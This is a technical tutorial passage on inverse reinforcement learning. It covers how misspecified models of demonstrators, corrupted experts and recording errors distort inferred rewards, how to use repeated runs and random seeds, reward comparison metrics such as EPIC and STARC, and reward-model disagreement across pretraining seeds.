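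Asking demonstrators about their aims does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that those answers are mostly true. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

A learner could instead estimate the planner on tasks with known rewards and then apply it to other tasks, provided the demonstrator plans the same way on both. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical challenges.

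Partial knowledge of how the demonstrator decides can also be enough to suggest what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. She calls his bet. If she estimates her chances from the cards, she expects to win, so calling suggests that she wants the money. If she estimates them from how Bob is playing, she expects to lose, so calling suggests that she wants to flatter him by letting him win.

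If we could read Alice's decision procedure as a program, we would see which estimate she used. But we would have to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, which is far harder to establish for a brain than for a labelled program. We would still be assuming that Alice acts sensibly on her estimate.

### A corrupted expert or an unreliable one

Similar ambiguity arises when something outside the demonstrator changes its actions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that wants to match an expert but sees only a corrupted version of its policy:

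observed policy = (1 − η) × expert's policy + η × noise distribution.

Here η is the corruption rate. Suppose an expert at the panel always presses green, and a fault replaces 30% of the expert's presses with red. The learner's demonstrations are then 70% green and 30% red.

A formula from Sriraman and colleagues gives a different expert that produces the same observations with a corruption rate of only 10%. This expert chooses

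green with probability (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.778,

red with probability (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.222.

After the fault replaces 10% of its presses with red, the observed probabilities are

green: 0.9 × 0.778 = 0.70,

red: 0.9 × 0.222 + 0.1 = 0.30.

No number of presses can distinguish the two experts, and the same construction works for any noise distribution. But the inferred reward depends on which expert made the presses. If the unreliable expert is Boltzmann-rational with k = 1, green is worth ln(0.778/0.222) = 1.25 more than red. The reliable expert never chooses red, so its choices set no upper limit on how much more green is worth.

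A learner that knows the corruption rate and the noise distribution can subtract the noise and recover the expert's policy. Knowing that the expert is deterministic would also be enough here, because it rules out the unreliable expert. More generally, if the corruption rate is at most α and the noise never gives any single action a probability above ρ, a deterministic expert's action appears at least 1 − α of the time and every other action at most αρ of the time. The expert's action is therefore certain to be the most frequent if α(1 + ρ) < 1. This requires a corruption rate below 50% if the corrupted actions are always red, or below 80% if they are spread equally over the four buttons.

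If the fault is in the recording rather than the panel, a second recorder with independent faults of the same kind would also separate the two cases. Both recorders would show red for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of presses if the expert is reliable, and for 0.222 + 0.778 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 23% if the expert is unreliable.

Correcting for noise can take a lot of data even when the noise is known. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recorded trajectories a learner needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)ᴴ, where η is the probability that a step is corrupted and H is the number of steps. With 10% corruption and 100 steps, this factor is about 38,000, because only one trajectory in 38,000 has no corrupted steps. The growth is at most polynomial if the learner acts for itself and asks the noisy expert what it would do in the states the learner reaches, because a wrong answer then doesn't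 send the rest of the trajectory off course.

The experiments used small neural networks that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. At each symbol, the expert had a 20% chance of making its first error, and everything after that error was random. Networks trained on the expert's own demonstrations learned nothing from more than a million interactions. Existing methods that query the expert about the learner's own attempts also failed. The new methods, in which the learner always took its most probable action during an attempt, reached perfect accuracy. All these methods learn a policy, so anyone who wants the reward would still have to infer it from the learned policy's behaviour.

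### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

No simple behavioural model describes people exactly, so it matters which errors in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes one model while the demonstrator follows another. They ask whether the learned reward still has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

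| Model the learner assumes | Demonstrators for which the best policies are still right | Demonstrators for which the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that sometimes take every action and take the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational with any positive coefficient |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with any positive coefficient |
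| Optimal | Only optimal ones | None, except in trivial cases |

Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality therefore does fairly little harm if the learner needs only the best policy. Suppose a commuter values the motorway at 3, the bus at 2 and the side streets at 0, but rarely thinks of the bus. The commuter takes the motorway on 70% of evenings, the side streets on 25% and the bus on 5%. The learner correctly infers that the motorway is best, but it ranks the side streets above the bus. If the motorway closes, an agent with the learned reward will take the side streets, even though the commuter values the bus more.

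A learner can infer the wrong preference if it confuses the two standard models of random behaviour, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train worth 1 or go to an interchange with ten connections, each worth 0.9. With k = 1, a maximum-causal-entropy traveller values the interchange at 0.9 + ln 10 ≈ 3.2, because the soft maximum rises with the number of options. The traveller therefore goes there about 90% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the interchange is worth about 2.2 more than the direct train, although it is worth 0.1 less.

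A learner that assumes optimal behaviour cannot treat any action as a mistake. If a commuter takes the side streets once, the learner must conclude that they are as good as the motorway.

Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the assumed transition probabilities, however small, is safe for any of the standard models. The same is true of the discount factor whenever actions affect the next state. In the two-state example, suppose the demonstrator gets a reward of −1 for each step into state 2 and 0 for each step into state 1, so it prefers state 1. The demonstrator's discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. One reward that fits under this assumption is the true reward plus potential shaping, with a potential of 0 for state 1 and 200 for state 2. At a discount factor of 0.89, the shaping does not quite cancel, and each step into state 2 gains an extra 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the best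 policy under the learned reward is always to choose state 2.

However, if the learner also plans with a discount factor of 0.9, the shaping cancels and the learner correctly prefers state 1. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, this holds for any reward that fits, because planning with the same wrong discount factor and transition probabilities used for inference reproduces the demonstrator's most frequent actions, which are its best ones. The inferred reward can lead to bad actions if someone corrects the error without inferring the reward again, or uses the reward in a new environment. Like the earlier theorems about new environments, this theorem concerns the worst reward that fits.

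Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging under the measure that Skalse and Abate use. With k = 1, a demonstrator who values one option at 0.004 more than another chooses it 50.1% of the time. If the difference is reversed, that falls to 49.9%. The two policies are almost identical, but their rewards rank the options in opposite orders. Because the measure ignores a reward's overall scale, it treats mistaking one reward for the other as the largest possible error, even though choosing the wrong option loses only 0.004 in value.

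Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also studied how sensitive reward inference is to a wrong model of the human. They measured error by the L₂ distance between rewards, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small for rewards that favour opposite behaviour, as in the last example, and large for rewards that differ only by potential shaping. They also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

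Many of Hong and colleagues' results also depend on strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. The likelihood therefore has one distinct peak, and a small error in the model can move that peak only a little. Skalse and Abate point out that Hong and colleagues do not say whether the condition usually holds.

For a choice between two options, the curvature is the Fisher information, k² p(1 − p), from the previous section. Suppose the true difference is 1 and a flaw in the model lowers the share of choices that favor the better option by one percentage point. With a noisy demonstrator (k = 1), the share falls from 73.1% to 72.1% and the learner estimates a difference of 0.95. With a reliable one (k = 10), it falls from nearly 100% to 99% and the estimate is 0.46. The same error distorts the estimate more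 with the reliable demonstrator because the likelihood is much flatter when mistakes are rare.

Simulations by Chan and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Wrong models sometimes caused large errors in the learned reward, but Skalse and Abate report that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) on learners that are wrong about which options the demonstrator had, which can be catastrophic. For example, if the learner doesn't know that the bus drivers were on strike, a month without bus trips looks like a strong dislike of buses.

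### Errors in the recording

A recording error, unlike a demonstrator's error, doesn't affect what happens next. If a robot slips into water, its next step starts there, but if a sensor wrongly reports water, the robot continues from its actual position. A learner that has a model of the environment can sometimes use this difference to tell the two kinds of error apart, for example when the recorded position makes an impossible jump.

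The method of Fahim and colleagues looks for a temporal-logic formula that fits some plausible version of each record, without using a model of the environment. It treats a record as a table of yes-or-no entries, one for each statement at each step. The user sets an upper limit on the Hamming distance between a record and the truth, which is the number of entries that differ. Two statements over two steps give four entries, so at most one error allows five possible trajectories. Three statements over ten steps allow 31 possibilities with at most one error and 31,931 with at most four.

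The learner receives records labelled as desired or undesired behaviour. A solver searches for a small formula while selecting possible trajectories for each record. The trajectories selected for desired records must satisfy the formula, and those selected for undesired records must violate it. The solver tries to select at least one trajectory for every record, but it may skip a limited share of records, up to 25% in the main test.

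In that test, the true rule for an air-conditioning system was "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". Fahim and colleagues altered the records in four ways. In three of the four cases, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature and the delay. They also tested six other rules. For one of them, "once x₁ holds, x₀ holds from then on", the method returned "whenever x₁ holds, x₀ holds too".

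None of the ten learned formulas was equivalent to the true one. An existing method that allows for wrong labels, but not for wrong records, did worse and often lost all information about timing. When the experimenters required that method to use certain variables, it gave the same formula as the new method in four of the ten tests. It took at most 6 seconds, while the new method took up to 73. Fahim and colleagues judged by inspection how close the formulas were and left a numerical measure to future work. The evidence that modelling recording errors helps is therefore still weak.

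The method also ignores how probable the errors are. If the user allows one misread press per record, the rule "green, later blue" fits ten records of green, white, white as well as it fits one. But if the recorder misreads 1% of presses independently, the probability that it misread a final blue press all ten times is at most 10⁻²⁰. A method that used likelihoods would penalize the rule heavily for this, while one that only limits the distance doesn't penalize it at all.

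### Independent noise and systematic bias

Independent errors average out if the learner models them. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 70% of evenings, and a camera reports the wrong route 10% of the time, whichever route it was. The camera reports the motorway on

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

of evenings. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true share as (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7, although it needs about 67% more evenings for the same precision. A learner that ignores the errors estimates the motorway's advantage as ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66, assuming k = 1, and not the correct 0.85. More data does not correct this, but the learner at least gets the sign right.

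A systematic bias can make the learner infer the opposite of the true preference. Suppose the commuter would prefer the side streets by 0.25 if fully informed, but an out-of-date satellite navigation system exaggerates the delays there. This adds 1.10 to the apparent value of the motorway, so the commuter behaves as if the motorway were better by 0.85. The table shows what a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with k = 1 would conclude if the commuter still took the motorway 70% of the time.

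| Evenings observed | Estimated advantage of the motorway | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.51 to 2.20 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.98 |

The true value of −0.25 lies inside the first interval and outside the other two. With more data, the learner's interval narrows around the wrong value, because its standard error measures only the random variation that its model allows for.

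Armstrong and Mindermann stress that many human errors are systematic in this way, including overconfidence and underestimating how long a task will take. They cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes can mislead a learner that assumes noisy rationality. If independent noise causes a particular mistake 1% of the time, the probability of making it five times in a row is one in ten billion, so a learner with that model will conclude that the demonstrator wanted the result.

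Observing more evenings of the same kind cannot reveal the bias, because the wrong model fits the 70% motorway share perfectly. Observing the commuter under different conditions, such as with the navigation system off, can reveal it. On those evenings, the commuter takes the motorway only 44% of the time. With 100 evenings of each kind, the difference between the two shares is nearly four times its standard error, so a single fixed preference for the motorway cannot explain both.

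The learner cannot infer from the gap which evenings show what the commuter really wants. The navigation system may be misleading the commuter, or the commuter may enjoy following its directions. To decide between these explanations, the learner needs information about the planner, for example that the commuter cares about travel time and believed the times on the screen.

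## What repeated runs with different random seeds show

A learner that draws random numbers can return different answers from the same demonstrations, so researchers repeat runs with several random seeds and check how well the results agree. The value of this check depends on what the seed changes. A new seed for the learning program would not correct for the commuter's faulty navigation system, because the program would still learn from data from the same evenings.

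### What each kind of repetition varies

| Repetition | What changes | What stays the same | Possible without the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations | The demonstrator's random choices, chance events in the environment, recording errors | The demonstrator's aim and habits, the environment | No |
| New environment draws only | Chance events, such as slips | The demonstrator's policy and the random numbers behind its choices | Only with a simulator and the demonstrator's policy |
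| Resampling | Which recorded demonstrations the learner receives, and how often | The set of recorded demonstrations | Yes |
| New learner seed | Starting values, order of the data, random steps in the search | The demonstrations | Yes |

One seed often changes several things at once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses nine seeds, each setting the networks' initial parameters, the environment's random events, the trajectories selected for comparison and the preference labels. The spread of results across such seeds measures how much the whole procedure varies, but not how much each source contributes.

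A seed also may not control all the randomness in a run. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from how people cross a road and overtake on a highway in two simulators. In the crossing task, their seed fixes the networks' starting values and the randomness in training but not the order of the environment's episodes, so two runs with the same seed can still differ.

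Testing adds noise of its own. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines labels that sort training problems by difficulty, based on a language model's sampled answers. Models trained with different seeds gave sets of problems with an overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical sets. But labelling the problems twice with the same trained model gave an overlap of only 0.798. Repeating the measurement therefore reproduced

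(1 − 0.798) / (1 − 0.751) ≈ 81%

of the apparent disagreement between seeds. A researcher who wants to attribute a difference to the training seed should first test one trained model twice.

### An accidental rule on the panel

Suppose a demonstrator at the four-button panel wants only "green at least once", always succeeds and has no other habits. Each of the 37 sequences that contain green is then equally likely. Of these, 19 happen to avoid red, so the false rule "never red" fits three independent demonstrations with probability

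(19/37)³ ≈ 0.14.

It fits ten demonstrations with probability 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Now suppose the learner assumes that the demonstrator always succeeds and picks the most likely of the three original candidates. When all three demonstrations avoid red, "never red" is more likely than the true rule because it allows only 27 sequences. Over many independent sets of three demonstrations, the learner returns "green at least once" 85% of the time, "never red" 13%, and "green, later blue" 2%.

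One unlucky set of three demonstrations is green, white, green; white, green, blue; and blue, green, white. These demonstrations are 2.6 times as likely under "never red" as under the true rule. The learner returns "never red" every time it is rerun on them with 100 different seeds, because the seed does not change the demonstrations or the likelihoods. Three new demonstrations have an 86% chance of including a red press, which would rule out "never red".

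The more candidates the learner considers, the more likely it is that a false one fits the demonstrations by chance. If the learner also considers bans on blue and on white, at least one false ban fits all three demonstrations in 39% of samples.

A learner can pool fresh demonstrations or use each set separately. If it pools five sets of three, "never red" fits all 15 demonstrations only about once in 22,000 times. Running the learner on each set separately gives less reliable answers, but shows how often a learner with only three demonstrations goes wrong.

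### When no new demonstrations are available

If the demonstrator is no longer available, the learner can resample the recorded demonstrations. A standard method, the bootstrap, draws as many demonstrations as the original set contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. This does not help with the unlucky set above, because none of its demonstrations contains red, so "never red" fits every resample too.

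Resampling is more useful for finding conclusions that depend on very few demonstrations. If one of ten demonstrations contains red, a resample omits it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The rule "never red" then fits about a third of the resamples, showing that the evidence against it comes from a single demonstration.

Another option is to simulate new demonstrations from the inferred aim and check whether the learner recovers it. Kim and colleagues ran such a check on a measure of how people's planning changes near a vehicle. They simulated as many episodes as each participant had played, and the recovered ranking of participants had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking used in the simulation. This test can show that a method needs more data, but it assumes that the fitted model is right. On the panel, the test would appear to confirm the false rule "never red", because a simulated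 demonstrator that follows the rule never presses red, and the learner therefore recovers it 98% of the time.

### A crossed design

A crossed design separates the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the learner's seed. The experimenter collects K independent sets of demonstrations and runs the learner on each set with the same L seeds. If the result of each run is a number, such as the estimated advantage of the motorway, the two variances are approximately

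seed variance = average, over the K sets, of the variance across seeds

data variance = variance of the K set averages − seed variance / L.

The subtraction is necessary because averaging over a few seeds leaves some seed noise in each set's average. The squared standard error of the overall average is then

data variance / K + seed variance / (K × L).

Extra seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose each set contains 100 evenings of the commuter's choices, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22 between sets, and the learner's seed adds a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares three ways to use 20 runs.

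| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 set, 20 seeds | 0.22 |
| 10 sets, 2 seeds each | 0.07 |
| 20 sets, 1 seed each | 0.05 |

With one set, a researcher who looked only at the spread across seeds would report a standard error of 0.1/√20, or 0.02, about a tenth of the correct value. Using 20 sets gives the most precise average, but with one seed per set the researcher can't separate variation between sets from variation between seeds.

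These formulas assume that no seed is consistently better or worse across sets. Researchers can check this with a crossed design. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that imitate demonstrations, four seeds of one method scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 after training on 50 demonstrations. The same seeds scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 after training on 200. No seed was reliably better at every amount of data.

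With a simulated demonstrator, an experimenter can vary the demonstrator's seed as a third factor. If the program keeps separate random numbers for the demonstrator, the environment and the learner, testing every combination of three seeds for each takes 27 runs. Comparing runs that differ in only one seed then shows the effect of that source of randomness.

Using the same seeds for different methods also makes comparisons between them more precise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs every variant of its method with the same 50 seeds and averages the differences between runs that share a seed, so luck that affects both runs equally cancels out.

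### Reading disagreement and agreement

When runs on the same demonstrations give different answers, the first step is to compare the answers' scores, meaning how well each fits the demonstrations after any penalty for complexity. If one run's answer scores clearly worse than another's, its search stopped too early. If the scores are equal, the demonstrations and the prior do not determine the answer.

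For example, suppose the demonstrations on the panel contain only green and white, and the learner must choose one colour to ban. "Never red" and "never blue" fit equally well, so a learner that breaks ties at random returns each in about half of its runs. A better search would not break the tie. If a run returned "never white", its search would have failed, because that rule does not fit the demonstrations.

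Finding the same automaton in several runs is stronger evidence for it than finding it in several rounds of one run. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, the rounds of a run are not independent. Many produce the same automaton because the search rejects some changes and regularly returns to earlier lists of labels.

Agreement between runs with different seeds shows that the procedure is stable, but that stability can come from assumptions shared by every run rather than from the demonstrations. In the two-state example, one learner assumes that reward depends only on the state, and another assumes that staying put earns no reward. Each learner returns the same answer with every seed, but the two learners' answers differ.

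The environment can have the same effect. On the panel without a red button, a learner that prefers short rules will omit a ban on red in every run, whether or not the demonstrator followed one. Similarly, all 20 runs on Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning robot returned the same two formulas, and neither was the rule the robot followed.

The assumptions that large neural networks introduce are harder to see. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers normally build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The prompts included requests to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The Llama-based models ranked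 words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower.

Differences in preference data cannot fully explain this. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same data. The one based on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. They found the same contrast in the language models before reward training. If a researcher retrained only one of these reward models with new seeds, every run would start from the same language model, so the runs could agree because they share its biases.

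### How much a number of runs can support

Suppose each run returns a particular answer with probability p, which we can call its recurrence rate. All n runs return it with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound of

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Identical answers | 95% lower bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
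| 50 of 50 | 0.94 |

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives an interval of 92.9% to 100% for 50 successes out of 50. The interval's lower end is slightly below the table's 94% because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions.

The table assumes that the researcher named the answer before the runs. If any answer counts as long as every run gives it, a small number of runs is less convincing. For example, a learner that chooses between two answers by coin toss will give the same answer in all five runs 6% of the time.

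Even when all the runs agree, the learner can also have a rare alternative answer that didn't appear in any of them. If it finds a second answer in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that the answer won't appear in 20 runs. The researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The bound applies only to the kind of repetition that produced it. In the panel example, 20 learner seeds on the unlucky demonstrations support a recurrence rate of at least 0.86 for "never red" on those demonstrations. The actual recurrence rate of "never red" across fresh sets of three demonstrations is 0.13.

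A small sample can mislead in the same way when runs produce scores. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average score. The average across tasks fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

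Some common summaries can hide disagreement between runs. The interquartile mean reduces the influence of outliers by discarding the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses it because scores across seeds sometimes had long tails or formed two groups. With nine seeds, the interquartile mean discards the two highest and two lowest scores. That may be reasonable for comparing methods' typical performance. But if two of the nine runs inferred a different aim and scored lowest as a result, the summary would exclude both.

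### Comparing specifications

Before counting how often an answer recurs, a researcher has to decide which answers are the same. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that several automata can represent one task. A program can test whether two automata are equivalent by running both on the same symbols from their initial states and listing every pair of states they can reach together. They are equivalent if there is no pair in which one accepts and the other rejects. If there is such a pair, the symbols that led to it form a sequence that only one of them accepts. Two automata with four and five states have at most 20 pairs to check.

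Suppose 20 runs return 20 automata with different internal structures, and the test shows that 15 represent one rule and five represent another. The recurrence rate of the more common rule is about 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. Without the test, no two runs would appear to agree.

When two rules are not equivalent, the probability that they disagree on a sequence measures how much they differ. This probability depends on where the sequences come from. The table compares "green at least once" with "green at least once, and never red".

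| Source of sequences | Probability of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Random pressing | 18/64 = 0.28 |
| A demonstrator who wants only green | 18/37 = 0.49 |
| Any source, without a red button | 0 |

This measure can also reveal large errors in formulas that look similar to the true one. In one test by Fahim and colleagues, the true rule was "x₀ never holds", and their method returned "x₀ does not hold at the first step". If each record has five steps and x₀ holds at random half the time, the two formulas disagree on 1/2 − 1/32, or about 47%, of records. The researchers altered the records at random but list only one learned formula per setting, so their results do not show how often another random alteration of the same kind would lead to the same formula.

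### Comparing rewards

Rewards need a comparison that ignores harmless differences. EPIC, which stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping. For a reward r(s, a, s′), the standard form is

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn independently from fixed distributions. As *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) explains, EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms across a chosen set of transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance,

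√((1 − ρ)/2).

The correlation also ignores differences in scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.7 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The table shows the conversion applied to two of the rewards from the two-state example. The discount factor is 0.9, and the averages weight both states equally.

| Step | Log-probability reward | Standard form | State-only reward | Standard form |
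|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | −0.22 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stay in state 2 | −0.22 | 0.69 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 1.54 | −0.69 |

The two rewards have zero correlation before conversion to standard form, but their standard forms are identical, so their EPIC distance is zero. A researcher who compared seeds by raw correlation could therefore report complete disagreement between runs that had found equivalent rewards.

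Unlike EPIC, STARC metrics use the environment's transition probabilities and so ignore S′-redistribution. To compare two reward functions, one version replaces each action's reward with its average over next states, subtracts the value of the current state and adds the discounted value of the next state, with values calculated for a fixed reference policy such as random choice. It then scales the two resulting functions to length 1 and takes half the distance between them.

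In the earlier example of S′-redistribution, the reward for reaching the goal and the reward for missing it both average 0.9 for action A and 0.1 for action B. Choosing between the actions at random averages 0.5. Subtracting that average leaves 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B under both rewards, so the STARC distance between them is zero.

When A's success rate rises to 99%, the reward for reaching the goal becomes 0.445 for A and −0.445 for B. The reward for misses becomes −0.005 for A and 0.005 for B. After scaling, the two sets of rewards are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

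*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the EPIC distance gives an upper bound on how much the performance of the resulting policies can differ, while STARC metrics also give a lower bound. A large EPIC distance between the rewards learned in two runs can therefore be harmless, but a large STARC distance means that some policy would do badly under one reward while improving under the other.

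Both kinds of distance are estimates when the learner has to sample transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) tested EPIC on rewards that were equivalent by construction, so the correct distance was zero. With few sampled transitions, EPIC was less accurate than the method the paper proposes. Part of the measured distance between rewards learned with different seeds may therefore come from sampling too few transitions.

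### Testing answers in changed environments

Even rewards with a distance of zero can lead to different behaviour under new conditions, as the log-probability and state-only rewards do when the discount factor changes. A researcher with a simulator can plan with the reward from each run in several changed environments and compare the resulting actions. The researcher can also score the policy from each run using the rewards from the other runs. If a policy scores well only under its own reward, it may depend on features that the demonstrations did not determine.

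Distance to a known reward can also be a poor guide to performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used ten seeds to test methods that repeatedly revise a reward function. On one set of robot tasks, the methods' rewards had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from a reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the methods' rewards, distance had almost no correlation with benchmark scores (−0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on a second set). The methods designed rewards rather than inferring them from demonstrations, but the result is a reason to test behaviour as well as measure distance.

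### Evidence from studies with several seeds

Much of the concern about seeds comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the random seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports that, in a study of a set of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), more than half of comparisons based on five runs per task could show an improvement where none existed. When the study accounted for statistical uncertainty, several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

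Large differences between seeds still occur. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with the same design learned to reach goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Their test success rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, although they performed similarly in training.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called a related problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if its runs perform equally well on data like the training data but differently on other data. A learner that infers aims would probably show this pattern when several aims fit the demonstrations and different runs find different ones.

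Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward models for underspecification by varying the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds separately. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each language model into five reward models with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

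On data like their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, at every model size.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had the reward models score each other's choices. Models gave significantly lower scores to responses chosen by a model with a different pretraining seed than to those chosen by a model with the same one. A researcher who varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have underestimated the disagreement. Training a language model to earn a high reward increased the disagreement further, because its responses moved away from the data on which the reward models agreed.

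Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning. Some errors remained because all the models shared them. For example, language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

The size of such disagreements is hard to judge from raw scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with a shared, frozen language model. The variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. However, Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt does not change how it compares the responses. Some of the variance may therefore come from harmless differences in this constant between models.

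The scale of a reward model's scores can also vary between seeds. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), three seeds of a standard reward model had accuracies between 74.3% and 74.9%, but the average gap between the scores of paired responses differed by about 8%.

Fewer studies report seeds for rewards inferred from demonstrations. Kim and colleagues trained separate reward functions for 52 people in a crossing task and 47 in a highway task, and repeated the training three times on the same data. Across runs, the model correctly predicted between 64.3% and 65.1% of actions in the crossing task and between 71.5% and 72.0% in the highway task. The inferred rewards varied more, with an average correlation between runs of about 0.80 for crossing and 0.87 for the highway. These are raw correlations, so some of the variation may come from reward shaping that doesn't change the optimal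 policy.

They also inferred how far ahead each person planned, and how much this changed near another vehicle. On the highway, the correlation between runs for this change was only 0.17 to 0.28. Averaging over runs makes such a measure more reliable. If the correlation between single runs is c, the correlation between two independent averages of n runs each is

n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c).

For c = 0.2, this gives 0.43 for averages of three runs, and reaching 0.8 requires 16 runs. The low correlation affected the study's conclusions about people. Participants who reported more impulsive behaviour tended to show a larger change in planning near a vehicle. Without adjustment for task scores, this relationship was statistically significant for the average of the three runs (p = 0.048) but not for any single run.

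The reported agreement may be slightly too high. Kim and colleagues chose the training length for the part of the model that infers planning depth partly because the three seeds agreed best at that length, so new seeds would probably agree less.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses EPIC to measure how close inferred rewards are to the true one, and reports the mean and standard deviation. Its method allows demonstrations to come from several behaviours, each with its own reward. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target, but the demonstrations show different arm positions. The rewards for single behaviours were far from the true reward, and combining them by taking the highest value gave a closer match. If different seeds divided the demonstrations into different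 behaviours, comparing rewards behaviour by behaviour could therefore exaggerate how much the runs disagree.

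## Inferring what a language model was trained to pursue

A language model can also be the demonstrator. Developers first train a model to predict text, and often train it further on a reward, such as one that penalises toxic replies. Someone who has the finished model but not the reward can sample replies and try to infer what the further training encouraged. The state is the prompt and the reply so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. Unlike the commuter, a model can supply as many demonstrations as the learner wants, for any prompt.

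### From sampled replies to a reward

Part of the randomness in the replies is known exactly. The model gives each possible next token a score, and a program picks a token with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This is the Boltzmann formula with a rationality coefficient of 1/T. Whoever runs the model sets T, so the learner can recover the model's own probabilities, but inferring the reward also requires knowing how training turned the reward into those probabilities.

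Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model before this training. If β is the strength of the penalty and training reaches its optimum, the reward for reply y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

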